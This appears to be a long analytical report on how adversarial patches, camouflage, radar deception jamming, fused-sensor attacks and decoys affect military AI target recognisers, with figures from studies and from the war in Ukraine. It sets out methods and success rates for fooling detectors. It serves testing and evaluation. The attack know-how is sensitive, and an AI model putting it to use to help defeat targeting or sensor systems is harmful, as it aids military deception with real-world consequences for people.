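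In digital tests the strips did best, leaving cars with about 15% of their score, against 27% for the roof patch. On the real street the roof patch did better. It left 20% to 34%, about the same as in the digital tests, while the strips left 43% for a grey car and 75% for a white one. With the same two cars parked in the sun, the roof patch left 25% and 29%. The reversal is not a result of combining two papers, because Du and colleagues' own digital tests also put the strips ahead, by 81% to 71%.

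Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car. A small error in laying them out, an oblique view or a partial obstruction disturbs that relationship, while a roof patch moves with the car. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying only the placement, and the comparison rests on two cars.

The reversal also depends on the measure. Mean average precision (mAP) summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and averages the result over the classes. By mAP, the roof patch was slightly ahead even in the digital tests. Patches computed with simulated rain, snow and fog also reduced mAP further in all three placements than those computed without, although Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that adding weather does not help. A patch can greatly lower the average objectness score without doing the most harm to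 detection, because mAP depends on how real cars rank against false alarms.

The car park results are weaker than the headline range suggests. In digital tests of the car park scene by Du and colleagues, a random pattern on the roof left 49% of the detection score. In the actual car park, two of the three cars kept more than that under the computed patch (51% and 75%). The third kept 21%, but it stood in the shade and had scored lower than the others before the attack. Du's team did not film any car under a random print, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the computed design from the effect of covering the roof. A lower score also does not always hide a car. A car that normally scores 0.9 and keeps 75% of that averages about 0.67, still above the team's detection threshold of 0.5.

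YOLOv3 dates from 2018. Woo and Lee chose it partly because it reports a separate objectness score, which the attack lowers. More recent YOLO models have no such score, so this measure cannot be used on them. The attackers had full access to the model, and they also computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they would use it, taken from a similar height. Du and colleagues justify assuming full access because it is the worst case for the defender and is realistic when an army uses a publicly available detector. But the launcher crew at the edge of the wood would also have to anticipate the drone's view of that wood.

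### Newer detectors and models the attacker has not seen

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB tested a more modern detector in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026). They wanted a pattern that would pass for ordinary splinter camouflage, so they fixed the colours in advance and used a computer only to position the patches. As a control, they used random patterns in the same colours.

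The researchers dressed computer-rendered people in random and computed patterns and ran the detector YOLOv10. Its average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 on the random patterns and between 0.26 and 0.29 on the computed ones. This is good evidence that the design matters, not just the camouflage colours. Coverage also mattered, since the computed design lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 when the researchers pasted it as a patch onto people in photographs instead of covering their clothes.

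The patterns also worked on detectors that were not used to design them. Across YOLO versions 9 to 12, average precision fell by about 0.37 compared with the random patterns, with average falls for individual models ranging from 0.18 to 0.51. These detectors are closely related, so the test is weak evidence of how the patterns would affect a recogniser of a different design. The patterns were also sensitive to colour. Switching to another palette removed most of the effect, and even a single colour could be changed only within narrow limits. Mud, dust, fading and evening light all change colours in the field. The researchers left printing and colour calibration for later work.

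Other studies cover more varied detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) designed vehicle camouflage against two detectors and tested it on others. Average precision, scored to accept loosely fitting boxes, fell by at least 47.1%. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates in physical tests of 72.76% against convolutional networks, an older design, and 70.63% against vision transformers, a newer one. The rates were higher in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

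These physical tests did not use real vehicles. The 70% figures come from a car at 1:18 scale, and the image-editing study projected its camouflage onto models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used cars at 1:24 scale. A 1:18 car one metre from a camera looks about as large as a real car at 18 metres. Such a test can check colours, curved surfaces and viewing angles, but it leaves out haze over a hundred metres, drone vibration and accumulated dirt. The 1:24 study also found, in its wider tests, that the detector gets worse as the car recedes, but so does the camouflage, because its pattern loses the fine detail it needs.

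### Thermal cameras

A printed pattern that fools a colour camera may be almost invisible to a thermal camera, which records heat instead of reflected light. The light and dark parts of the print look the same in a thermal image if they have the same temperature and radiate equally well. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason designers cannot simply reproduce a visible pattern in hot and cold patches.

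Heat also spreads, and *AdvDyn* (2026) describes how this blurs the sharp edges that many computed patterns rely on and how the patterns drift as temperatures change. It proposes a surface that can change how strongly it radiates without changing temperature, so that the pattern could adapt to the scene. The Fraunhofer researchers cite a simpler method, clothing with a coarse black-and-white design that fooled thermal detectors while people were moving. A launcher is harder to disguise because its engine, exhaust and sunlit metal all change temperature during the day. Deceiving radar requires different methods.

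### Branches, nets and a vision-language detector

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with ordinary camouflage. The researchers, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a detector called GroundingDINO on real photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, which aims to reduce a signature in several kinds of sensor. GroundingDINO finds objects that match a written description, so the study is also useful evidence on recognisers that combine vision and language, though the result may not carry over to larger models that can describe a whole scene.

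The team trained the detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles in 15 classes. Its mAP was 86.6% on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8% on camouflaged ones. It was lowest for foliage, at 54.1%, followed by netting, at 60.4%. It was 75.4% for multi-spectral camouflage, but that figure is not strictly comparable because the team could find pictures for only four classes.

Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart once branches covered the turret or tracks. Covering a vehicle this way would help a crew that wants it misidentified more than one that wants it to go undetected.

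The camouflaged pictures came from the web and showed different vehicles in different places, so differences other than camouflage may account for some of the 30-point loss. A field trial could avoid this problem by photographing the same howitzer from the same spot with and without its net.

Stein and colleagues then used image-generating software to add camouflage to their training photographs. After retraining, mAP on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8% to 69.9%, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Drawing black bars across the training pictures raised it to 62.6%, so training on partly hidden vehicles accounted for a good part of the gain. The software drew convincing leaves and nets but poor multi-spectral camouflage. Retraining did not improve results on that type until the team fine-tuned the software on 14 pairs of images.

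### Are computed patterns worth the trouble?

A net hides a vehicle from people as well as software, and the crew doesn't need to know anything about the model. Smoke has the same advantages while it lasts. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed patterns posed less risk to the US military than the academic literature implied, because there were often cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

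Their main evidence was a trial in which a drone filmed a Jeep, with and without patches, from heights of up to 400 feet as the Jeep drove through foliage and desert. The team had full access to the three detectors it attacked. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. In the field, at about 100 feet (30 metres), they could make a detector register the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

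The trial conditions were difficult for the detectors as well as the patches. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The 30-metre limit doesn't apply in general, because the Australian roof patches lowered scores from 40 and 60 metres. The likely reason is that the number of pixels across the pattern matters more than the height, and a better lens can provide the same number from further away.

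The RAND team estimated that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to fool aircraft watching from many kilometres away, which would limit the method to targets that seldom move. They also calculated that a detector would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds if the patch had a 99% success rate. This assumes about 30 independent frames a second, but successive frames are not independent, so a vehicle could go undetected for much longer.

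Another of their experiments weakens the argument that attackers need to know too much. The team attacked a simple classifier of small pictures that was right 73% of the time. They cut its accuracy to 8% with full access, and to 18% without access to the model or its training data. That attack changed every pixel, so it doesn't show that a printed patch would transfer as well, but the newer work on vehicles and clothing also weakens the argument.

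*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) supports RAND's scepticism. It argues that much academic work ignores operational conditions, and that an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find a cyber attack more practical than a computed input. But for a launcher crew without such access, a computed design may add little to the cost if the crew is going to paint the vehicle or hang a printed cover over it anyway. It might also not matter that the pattern is conspicuous to people, because in RAND's scenario analysts review only what the software has flagged and might never look at a vehicle it missed.

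Small attack drones also get closer to their targets than other aircraft do. In June 2026, RFE/RL reported that Russia had begun painting military lorries in Ukraine with bold stripes, apparently to confuse drones that use AI to find targets. Some of these drones let an operator select an object, perhaps one that software has flagged, and dive at it. A pattern too small to affect a distant aircraft's camera could fill a diving drone's view, although the operator may already have chosen the target by then.

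TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes at least two paint patterns on the lorries and compares them with the paint on some of Russia's most important aircraft. There is no sign that anyone used an algorithm to design the stripes. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a lorry look unlike the pictures in a model's training set, which may be enough. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a similar explanation for the tyres that Russia had laid on the wings of parked aircraft, saying that they made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

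None of these accounts reports how many drones missed. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a commentary from the British defence institute, says the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera. Stripes that don't change a lorry's heat signature may fail against a drone that combines thermal and ordinary cameras.

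Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the other side can retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped lorries. The painters can then change the pattern. The Dutch results suggest that retraining may need fewer real photographs, since the team made 1,080 camouflaged pictures from photographs it already had. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but gave no details.

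Testers can settle part of the dispute for a particular recogniser by adding an ordinary net to the usual control covers and filming from the heights where the drone will fly. If the net hides the launcher as often as the computed print does, the developers should first improve the recogniser's performance against nets.

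## Can false radar signals fool a recogniser, and do extra sensors help?

A radar does not record colour, so painted stripes would do little against a drone that carried one. But a radar measures echoes of its own signal, and an opponent can transmit imitations of them. In simulations, false signals and altered radar images have misled recognisers in a large share of cases. There is much less evidence from real equipment. A second sensor helps if the same trick does not fool both sensors and the software gives each enough weight. Tests on driving systems show that neither condition is safe to assume.

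### What a radar recogniser receives

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. Since the pulse travels out and back, the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light:

Distance = (speed of light × delay) / 2

An echo that arrives after 20 microseconds comes from an object 3 kilometres away. The Doppler shift, a change in the echo's frequency, shows how fast the object is approaching or receding.

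Recognisers receive this information in different forms. Some take the digitised signal itself. Car radars usually supply a sparse set of points, each with a distance and a speed. Aircraft and satellites can produce a full image with synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAIPAS* that a SAR system sends pulses from successive positions along its flight path and combines the echoes in step. The path then acts like one very long antenna, which gives much finer detail than the aircraft's small antenna could.

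The resulting image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but each pixel's brightness shows how strongly a patch of ground reflected radio waves back to the aircraft. A flat metal panel can look almost black because it reflects the pulse away from the aircraft, while a corner where metal plates meet can be the brightest thing in the image. Only the side of a launcher that faces the radar returns a strong echo. The ground behind the launcher is black because no pulse reached it, regardless of where the sun is. If the crew turns the launcher, some bright spots vanish and others appear.

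People find these radar images hard to interpret. Lemeire and colleagues infer that an army probably relies on algorithms to read them, and that an attacker has less need to make a false pattern look natural.

### Noise and false echoes

Noise jamming raises the background noise until the radar can no longer pick out the real echo. Deception jamming, a form of sensor spoofing, imitates the echo. The jammer receives the radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back. An extra delay of two microseconds makes an object appear 300 metres further away, and a change in frequency gives it a false speed. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) traces modern deception jamming to digital memories developed in the 1990s, which can store a pulse and replay it almost perfectly.

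A false echo needs less power than noise jamming because it only has to exceed the radar's detection threshold. A jammer can produce many false echoes at once to overwhelm a search, or gradually lead an established track away from the real target.

A simple false echo might make the radar report an object but lack the detailed signature of a launcher, so the recogniser could still reject it. Testers therefore need to record separately whether the radar reported an object and what class the recogniser gave it.

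### An attenuation patch on images of ships

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, tried to hide ships in SAR images by darkening parts of each ship while leaving its general shape in place. Most patches instead replace part of the picture with a new pattern, which tends to stand out in a radar image.

The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, used a public dataset with 39,729 ships and tested the attacks on 100 randomly chosen images. They had full access to the detector, YOLOv5-M, and compared their patch with three existing ones.

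| Attack | mAP (%) | Ships missed (%) | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 4.0 | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4 | 6.5 | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2 | 8.7 | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0 | 30.4 | 0.668 |
| Attenuation patch | 37.2 | 41.3 | 1.021 |

The mAP in the table counts loosely fitting boxes as correct. With the patch, the detector still found almost 59% of the ships, although its mAP fell from 97.9% to 37.2%. If it also missed the 4% of ships that it missed without the patch, the attack success rate was about 39%. The rest of the fall in mAP came from false alarms, which rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image, and from poorly placed or low-confidence boxes. An attack that adds so many false detections might not suit a captain who wants to pass unnoticed.

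The comparison also favours the new patch. The researchers used the true labels to choose its size and position, but placed the rival patches at random, where they might not touch a ship. They did not report a control that darkened the ships by the same amount with a plain or random pattern, so dimness alone might explain part of the effect. The patch worked on five other detectors, but all were versions of YOLO.

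The whole experiment was digital. Zhang and colleagues envisage a jamming signal that would produce the same darkening in a real radar image, but they did not build or transmit one.

### Images that no signal could produce

Reproducing a change to a stored image with a real signal is hard. Radio waves add together, so the false signal can darken a spot only if its peaks meet the troughs of the real echo, pulse after pulse, as the aircraft moves. If the signal slips by half a wavelength, often only a few centimetres, it makes the spot brighter.

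A researcher can set any pixel in a stored radar image to any value, but some of the resulting images could never come from a real radar. The radar's processor computes each pixel from echoes gathered along the radar's whole path. Even a tiny object appears as a spot of a certain minimum size, and no echo could produce a smaller bright dot. A reflector in a shadow can't produce a bright spot either, because no pulse reaches it. Lemeire and colleagues point out that an earlier attack allowed changes in shadow regions anyway. A transmitter could put a false spot there, but that is a different threat model, because the attacker has to follow the radar's signal throughout its pass.

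*SRAW-Attack* (2026) bends the stored image so that the target and background shift slightly. This may reveal which features the recogniser relies on. But to produce the same image in the field, an opponent would have to move the echoes of the vehicle and the surrounding ground by matching amounts, and it is hard to think of an object that would do that.

In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), including researchers from the US Army's research laboratory, criticised many attacks for manipulating images arbitrarily without considering whether anyone could carry them out. Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, found that even attacks based on models of how objects scatter radio waves were only "pseudo-physical", because they applied those models to finished images and skipped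 the imaging process.

A valid test starts with something an opponent could place in the scene or transmit. Testers calculate what it would add to each echo along the flight path, combine that with the echoes from the real scene, and run the total through the radar's image-forming software. The image given to the recogniser then includes both the deception and its side effects, such as a blurred edge or a stray bright line. To check the calculation, testers can measure the same object with a real radar from a few angles.

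Lemeire and colleagues did most of the computer part of this procedure. They modelled reflectors on and around a vehicle and passed the simulated echoes through the usual steps of measurement and image formation. The simulated attacker knew the classifier and the radar's specifications but not the direction from which the radar would view the vehicle. In the best-known result, the attack succeeded 69.1% of the time against one classifier. However, the method leaves out waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, because it adds together separate images of the two. The vehicle images come from MSTAR, an American collection made in the 1990s.

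*SAIPAS* also reports that, as of November 2025, nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack against a SAR system, and all evaluations in the field relied on simulation. Classified work may have gone further, and the statement does not cover other kinds of radar.

### A spatio-temporal attack on radar signals

Other researchers work with the signal before it becomes an image. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks that classify jamming rather than vehicles. The networks decide which of ten kinds of jamming a radar is receiving, so that the radar can respond suitably. A jammer that disguises its method could prompt the wrong response and keep its false targets on the screen.

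The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, simulated 1,000 signals of each kind because real military recordings are classified. They used 100 of each for the attack tests. Without an attack, all nine networks classified more than 98% of these signals correctly. In this black-box test, the simulated attacker used a substitute network to compute a small change to the signal, then used the altered signal against the target network.

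To help the alteration work on the target too, the method cuts the signal into segments and applies random time shifts, noise or phase changes while it computes the alteration. Like averaging over sizes and angles when designing a camera patch, this keeps the alteration from depending on one exact alignment, or on how one network processes the whole signal.

Across the 72 pairings of substitute and target, the average success rate was 67.01%, compared with 56.65% for the best of eight existing methods. The 67.01% includes signals that were misclassified even without the attack, but these add at most about two percentage points. The choice of network had a larger effect. Changes computed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, 76.85% of the time, while those computed on recurrent networks fooled transformers only 42.55% of the time. The substitute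 and the target appear to have been trained on the same simulated data, an advantage that a real opponent might lack.

Xing and colleagues then simulated some effects of a real receiver. The attack kept a 100% success rate when they shifted the signal in time or rotated its phase. But they had selected 256 signals on which the attack already worked, and had designed the attack to withstand exactly these distortions. In a simulation of the filter that radars use to sharpen echoes, the false targets kept their full strength while the background noise rose by 5.8 decibels, or almost fourfold. They argue from detection theory that this rise is too small to set off the radar's alarms, but report no trial with a working alarm system.

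The researchers found these effects in simulation and leave tests on radio hardware to future work. Their simulation omits echoes that arrive by several routes and some effects of fast movement. Computing each alteration took 0.8 seconds, but they say combat calls for a response within microseconds.

### Countermeasures within the radar

Calatrava and colleagues divide the defences against deception jamming into prevention, detection and mitigation.

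Preventive methods make the radar signal hard to copy. If the radar changes every pulse, a jammer that replays the previous one sends back the wrong signal. However, varied pulses are harder to combine coherently, and a jammer can learn the pattern if the changes follow a regular sequence.

Statistical tests for false echoes need a good model of the real signal and a sensible threshold, and they get worse as the jamming becomes stronger relative to the real echo. Neural networks can avoid some of these requirements, but they need a lot of training data and may learn the peculiarities of a simulator. Xing's team attacked this kind of neural network defence.

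A tracking program can limit the harm from a false echo by keeping several explanations of the echoes open and discarding those in which the target moves implausibly. Some programs assume that the more distant of two echoes is false, because jammers often drag a track outwards. This rule can make the radar lose the real target if the jammer drags the track inwards instead.

Using several radars makes false signals easier to detect. If three radars at different sites measure their distances to a launcher, circles drawn around each radar at those distances will cross at the launcher. If a jammer adds the same false distance to each measurement, the circles will usually not meet at one point. However, Calatrava and colleagues warn that coordinated jammers can create false targets that look consistent from every site. One proposed remedy is to add passive receivers, which do not transmit, to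 the network.

### Two sensors and one decoy

The same reasoning supports using different kinds of sensor. If a deception fools a camera 20% of the time and a radar 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, it fools both in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so the second sensor cuts failures by four-fifths.

Independence is a strong assumption when an opponent designs the deception. A full-sized decoy with metal panels may fool the camera and the radar on the same occasions, because one object produces both signatures. If every failure coincides, the sensors fail together 20% of the time and the second one adds no protection.

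For two sensors with the same failure rate p, the general formula is:

Both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the failures, which ranges from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (they always coincide). If p is 20% and r is 0.5, the chance that both failures happen is 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12%, three times the 4% for independent failures.

Testers can measure how often a decoy fools both sensors at once only by running both on the same passes. Suppose the decoy fools each sensor in 40 of 200 passes. If the failures were independent, they would overlap in about 8 passes, a joint failure rate of 4%. If they overlap in 30, the rate is 15%. Separate camera and radar trials would each show a 20% failure rate but would not show the overlap.

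### How the fusion rule decides

Whether a joint failure is needed to deceive the system depends on how it combines the sensors. Suppose each sensor fails 20% of the time in two separate tests, one with a hidden launcher and one with a decoy. The outcomes are:

| Rule for reporting a launcher | Launcher hidden: independent failures | Launcher hidden: shared cause | Decoy reported: independent failures | Decoy reported: shared cause |
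|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 4% | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Both sensors detect it | 36% | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| At least two of three detect it | 10.4% | 20% | 10.4% | 20% |

The first rule protects against hiding but lets a decoy through if it fools just one sensor. The second rule blocks that decoy but misses a target that hides from just one sensor. Requiring a majority of three is a compromise, because one bad sensor cannot outvote two good ones. When a shared cause makes the sensors fail together, all three rules give 20%.

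Many systems combine weighted confidence scores instead of counting votes. Suppose a cover lowers the camera's score for a launcher to 0.2 while the radar still gives 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.55 and the system reports the launcher. If the camera has 80% of the weight, the combined score is 0.34 and the system misses the launcher despite the high radar score.

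A neural network that merges the sensors' data before it identifies objects learns these weights in training, and they can vary with the input. Testers have to discover them by corrupting one sensor at a time.

### Attacks on fused sensors

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera and a radar. They took recordings of real drives from the nuScenes dataset and altered either the pictures or the radar points in software. The camera attacks added blur and lens distortion. The radar attacks added false points, removed real ones or changed their distances.

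For CRN, one of the two object detectors, the strongest vertical blur reduced mAP from 47.3% to 35.4%, a loss of about a quarter. The worst radar attack reduced it from 57.5% to 53.0%, a loss of about 8%. The comparison is approximate because the two baselines differ, for reasons not given in the paper. The contrast was sharper in a model that estimates distances, where average error rose by 251% under the mildest vertical blur but by less than 3% when the researchers removed 70% of the radar points.

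The two object detectors first use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match. Most false points don't match, so the detectors discard them. This makes the models resistant to false radar data, but it also leaves the radar with too little influence to compensate when the camera fails. The results may not apply to a military system that relies mainly on radar, and the researchers did not attack both sensors at once.

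Adding a camera does not always protect a lidar system from false signals. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that false lidar signals could defeat all eight algorithms they tested, including some that also used a camera. They called this a frustum attack, after the cone-shaped region of space that each part of a camera's picture covers. A single camera judges distance poorly, so it does little to expose false lidar points that lie in the same direction as a real object.

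One object can also deceive several sensors directly. The survey describes a 2021 study by Cao and colleagues in which 3D-printed objects fooled the camera and lidar together and evaded every fused detector tested. In 2024 Li and colleagues extended this to one object that attacks camera, lidar and radar at once. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) suggests that such attacks need little inside knowledge. Its method designs objects using only the confidence scores of camera and camera-lidar detectors, and the objects also work on other systems. Objects like these are the shared causes that push the joint failure rate from 4% towards 20%.

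Zhou and colleagues recommend that a fused system estimate each sensor's reliability and check whether the sensors agree. If the radar shows a strong launcher signal but the camera shows no launcher, the system could flag the conflict for an analyst instead of averaging the two readings. An object that fools every sensor in the same way would pass this check. An opponent could also provoke conflicts on purpose to overload the analysts, so testers should count flags as well as errors.

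Few published tests address these questions. Khan and Islam (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of driverless vehicles and found little real-world testing and no defences that accounted for consistency between sensors. Their own example combined infrared and lidar spoofing in a simulation. DARPA's SABER programme could provide field evidence if the evaluators record each sensor's errors on the same runs.

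## Can a recogniser tell a decoy from the real thing?

The objects that fooled a camera, lidar and radar together worked because researchers had calculated how the software would respond to their shapes. A decoy that closely resembles the real thing needs no such calculation. A recogniser can tell them apart only if its sensors record some difference between them, and even a modest error rate is a serious problem when decoys outnumber real weapons. In Ukraine, decoys have drawn defenders' missiles and attention, but there is no public measurement of how often they fool AI.

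### Why retraining may not help

When a computed patch hides a car from a model, a person can still see the car in the image, and another model might detect it. The fault is in how the first model responds to the image, so developers can try to fix that model. With signature mimicry, the object really has the copied signature and the sensor reports it correctly. If a dummy launcher and a real one give off the same heat and return the same echoes, outputting "launcher" for both is the best a recogniser can do with that data, and retraining cannot help because the sensor recorded no difference between them.

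Most decoys are imperfect copies. An inflatable launcher may sag, or cast a shadow with the wrong outline. If the image shows such a flaw and the recogniser doesn't use it, retraining may well help. Testers can check for this by giving the same images to experienced analysts, or to a second model trained only to separate that decoy from the real vehicle. If either can tell them apart, the images contain a difference that the recogniser isn't using.

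### The lowest possible error

A launcher's signature changes with the light, the viewing angle and the temperature of its engine. Testers therefore have to compare how often each signature occurs among real launchers with how often it occurs among decoys.

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far two distributions differ. Take any group of signatures and work out how much more often real launchers fall into it than decoys do. TV is the gap for the group where that gap is widest. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of launchers and decoys, no recogniser can do better than this:

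Lowest average error = (1 − TV) / 2

A recogniser in effect labels one group of signatures "launcher". Its average error is half the share of launchers outside that group plus half the share of decoys inside it. The error is smallest for the group where the share of launchers inside exceeds the share of decoys inside by the most, which is the group that defines TV.

Suppose a thermal camera records only whether an engine is cold, warm or hot. The figures are invented:

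| Engine | Real launchers | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 40% |
| Warm | 30% | 40% |
| Hot | 60% | 20% |

The widest gap is in hot engines, which 60% of launchers have but only 20% of decoys. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 0.4, and the lowest possible average error is (1 − 0.4) / 2, or 30%. A recogniser that calls every hot vehicle a launcher reaches this limit, missing 40% of launchers and accepting 20% of decoys. More training would not lower this error, but a sharper camera or a second sensor might, because it could reveal a difference that engine heat does not.

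Real signatures have thousands of values instead of three, so testers cannot fill in such a table. But a trial can set a lower bound on TV, because the share of launchers detected minus the share of decoys accepted can never exceed TV. If a recogniser detects 90% of launchers and accepts 30% of decoys, TV is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error. A small difference between the two shares doesn't prove that TV is small, since a better recogniser might find a difference between launchers and decoys that this one missed.

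### Twenty launchers and eighty decoys

An opponent who can build decoys cheaply has no reason to build only one per launcher. Suppose an area contains 20 launchers and 80 decoys. If the recogniser detects 90% of the launchers and mistakes 30% of the decoys for launchers, it nominates 18 real targets and 24 false ones, so 43% of its nominations are real.

If developers reduce the acceptance rate for decoys to 5%, the recogniser nominates 4 decoys instead of 24, and 18 of its 22 nominations, or 82%, are real. An army that fires one missile at each nomination would save 20 missiles and still fire at the same 18 launchers. The opponent would need 480 decoys to produce 24 false nominations again. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a decoy and on how many the opponent can move and hide.

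Overall accuracy is also misleading when decoys outnumber launchers. If the recogniser had only the engine readings, 12 of the 20 launchers and 16 of the 80 decoys would look hot, so even a hot vehicle would more likely be a decoy. The rule with the fewest errors would be to call everything a decoy, which is right 80% of the time but identifies no launchers. A commander who insisted on finding 90% of the launchers would have to accept the warm vehicles as well as the hot ones. That would bring in 48 decoys in total, and only 27% of the nominations would be real launchers.

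Testers rarely know how many decoys an opponent will deploy, but they can measure the detection and acceptance rates in a trial, then calculate the share of real targets for several plausible numbers of decoys. The 82% above applies to one mixture of vehicles, and with 200 decoys the share would be 64%.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

In August 2024, Russia began sending Gerbera and Parodiya decoys deep into Ukraine with its armed Shahed drones. The Gerbera is made of foam and the Parodiya of wood. According to Maurin, both carry a reflector that strengthens their radar echo.

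Most official figures for the share of decoys among Russian drones come from Colonel Yurii Ihnat, head of communications at the Ukrainian Air Force Command. In February 2025 he put it at half (Romanenko, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, 2025). After a raid on 9 July 2025, Ihnat said that only a little over 300 of the drones were Shaheds (Censor.NET, *There were about 300 "Shaheds" today, rest are decoy UAVs*, 2025). Andriy Kovalenko, another official, counted 728 drones in that raid, which would make nearly 60% of them decoys. He added that decoys usually made up more than half (Interfax-Ukraine, *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys*, 2025).

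The share of decoys then seems to have fallen. Ihnat put it at about 40% in October 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung used Ukrainian Air Force reports to calculate a share of 38% for December 2025, when Russia launched 5,131 drones. The only figure for May 2026 is an unofficial estimate of 30% to 40% by the analyst Clément Molin, in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026). Russia still uses decoys in large numbers. Breaking Defense (2026), citing a RUSI analysis, describes strikes that begin with many hundreds of attack drones and decoys, sent to saturate the defences.

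Testers should score decoys separately from armed drones, because counting them together can make a defence look more effective than it is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* puts hits in December 2025 at 17.27% of all drones launched, but 28.21% of the armed ones. Including decoys therefore raises the defence's apparent success rate from about 72% to about 83%. These figures all depend on counts by one side in the war, but they are good enough to show why separate scores are needed.

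"Decoy" is also a less clear-cut class than a single label suggests. Ihnat warned that the Gerbera and other decoys can carry explosives, and according to Militarnyi, some carry reconnaissance equipment. If a recogniser correctly identified every Gerbera and the system then ignored them all, the armed ones would get through.

### What the decoys deceive

Decoys can affect people, radars and recognisers in different ways, and evidence about one says little about the others.

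The most direct evidence is about people. Two minutes after Maurin made his fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check the trench. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a less clear case. In December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines near Lyptsi that played recorded voices before an attack. The Ukrainians took the trench, but they had sent only robots, which the Russians had never faced before, so we can't tell how much the voices helped.

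The effect on air-defence radar is well documented, although the radar correctly detects a flying object and measures its position. In Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of an Associated Press report, Ihnat called each drone "just a point on the radar", with a speed, direction and altitude. Since the defenders cannot identify the drone in flight, they jam it or shoot at it. Even if they know that half the points are decoys, they have to treat every one as armed, so the decoys use up ammunition without changing anyone's beliefs about the raid as a whole.

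Cheap interceptors reduce this effect. Maurin puts the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500 and that of a Russian decoy at less than $10,000. If a decoy costs close to $10,000, the defender can use up to four interceptors on it before spending more than the attacker. Better recognition then matters less, at least until the defender runs short of interceptors or crews.

Maurin, who makes decoys, offers only hypotheses about AI recognisers. He suggests that a new fake signature may fool a system at first, but that the system will label it correctly once trained on confirmed examples. Even a decoy that fails might use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it.

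Reports from the front seldom show whether a recogniser can tell a decoy from the real thing. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, describes mannequins in trenches and raises the possibility that AI could mistake one for a soldier. A drone pilot could make the same mistake on a small screen, so a munition wasted on a dummy would not show whether the software was at fault. To find out, testers have to log whether the sensor detected the dummy, what class the recogniser gave it, whether a person accepted the label, and whether anyone fired.

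American doctrine gives another reason to keep the steps separate. According to Ryan and Singer, it treats the enemy's surveillance system as a means of reaching the commander who decides, and not normally as the target itself. Maurin wants deception aimed at the automated chain as well. By the American standard, a decoy has failed if it fools the recogniser but not the commander, whereas Maurin might count a decoy as a success if it only slows the recogniser down.

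### A drone shaped like a crow

Launcher decoys are meant to attract attacks, but mimicry can also help a drone be ignored. The O1, a small surveillance drone made by the American start-up Ornadyne, looks like a crow and flies by flapping its wings. The company tested it at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2026, during an event called Game of Drones.

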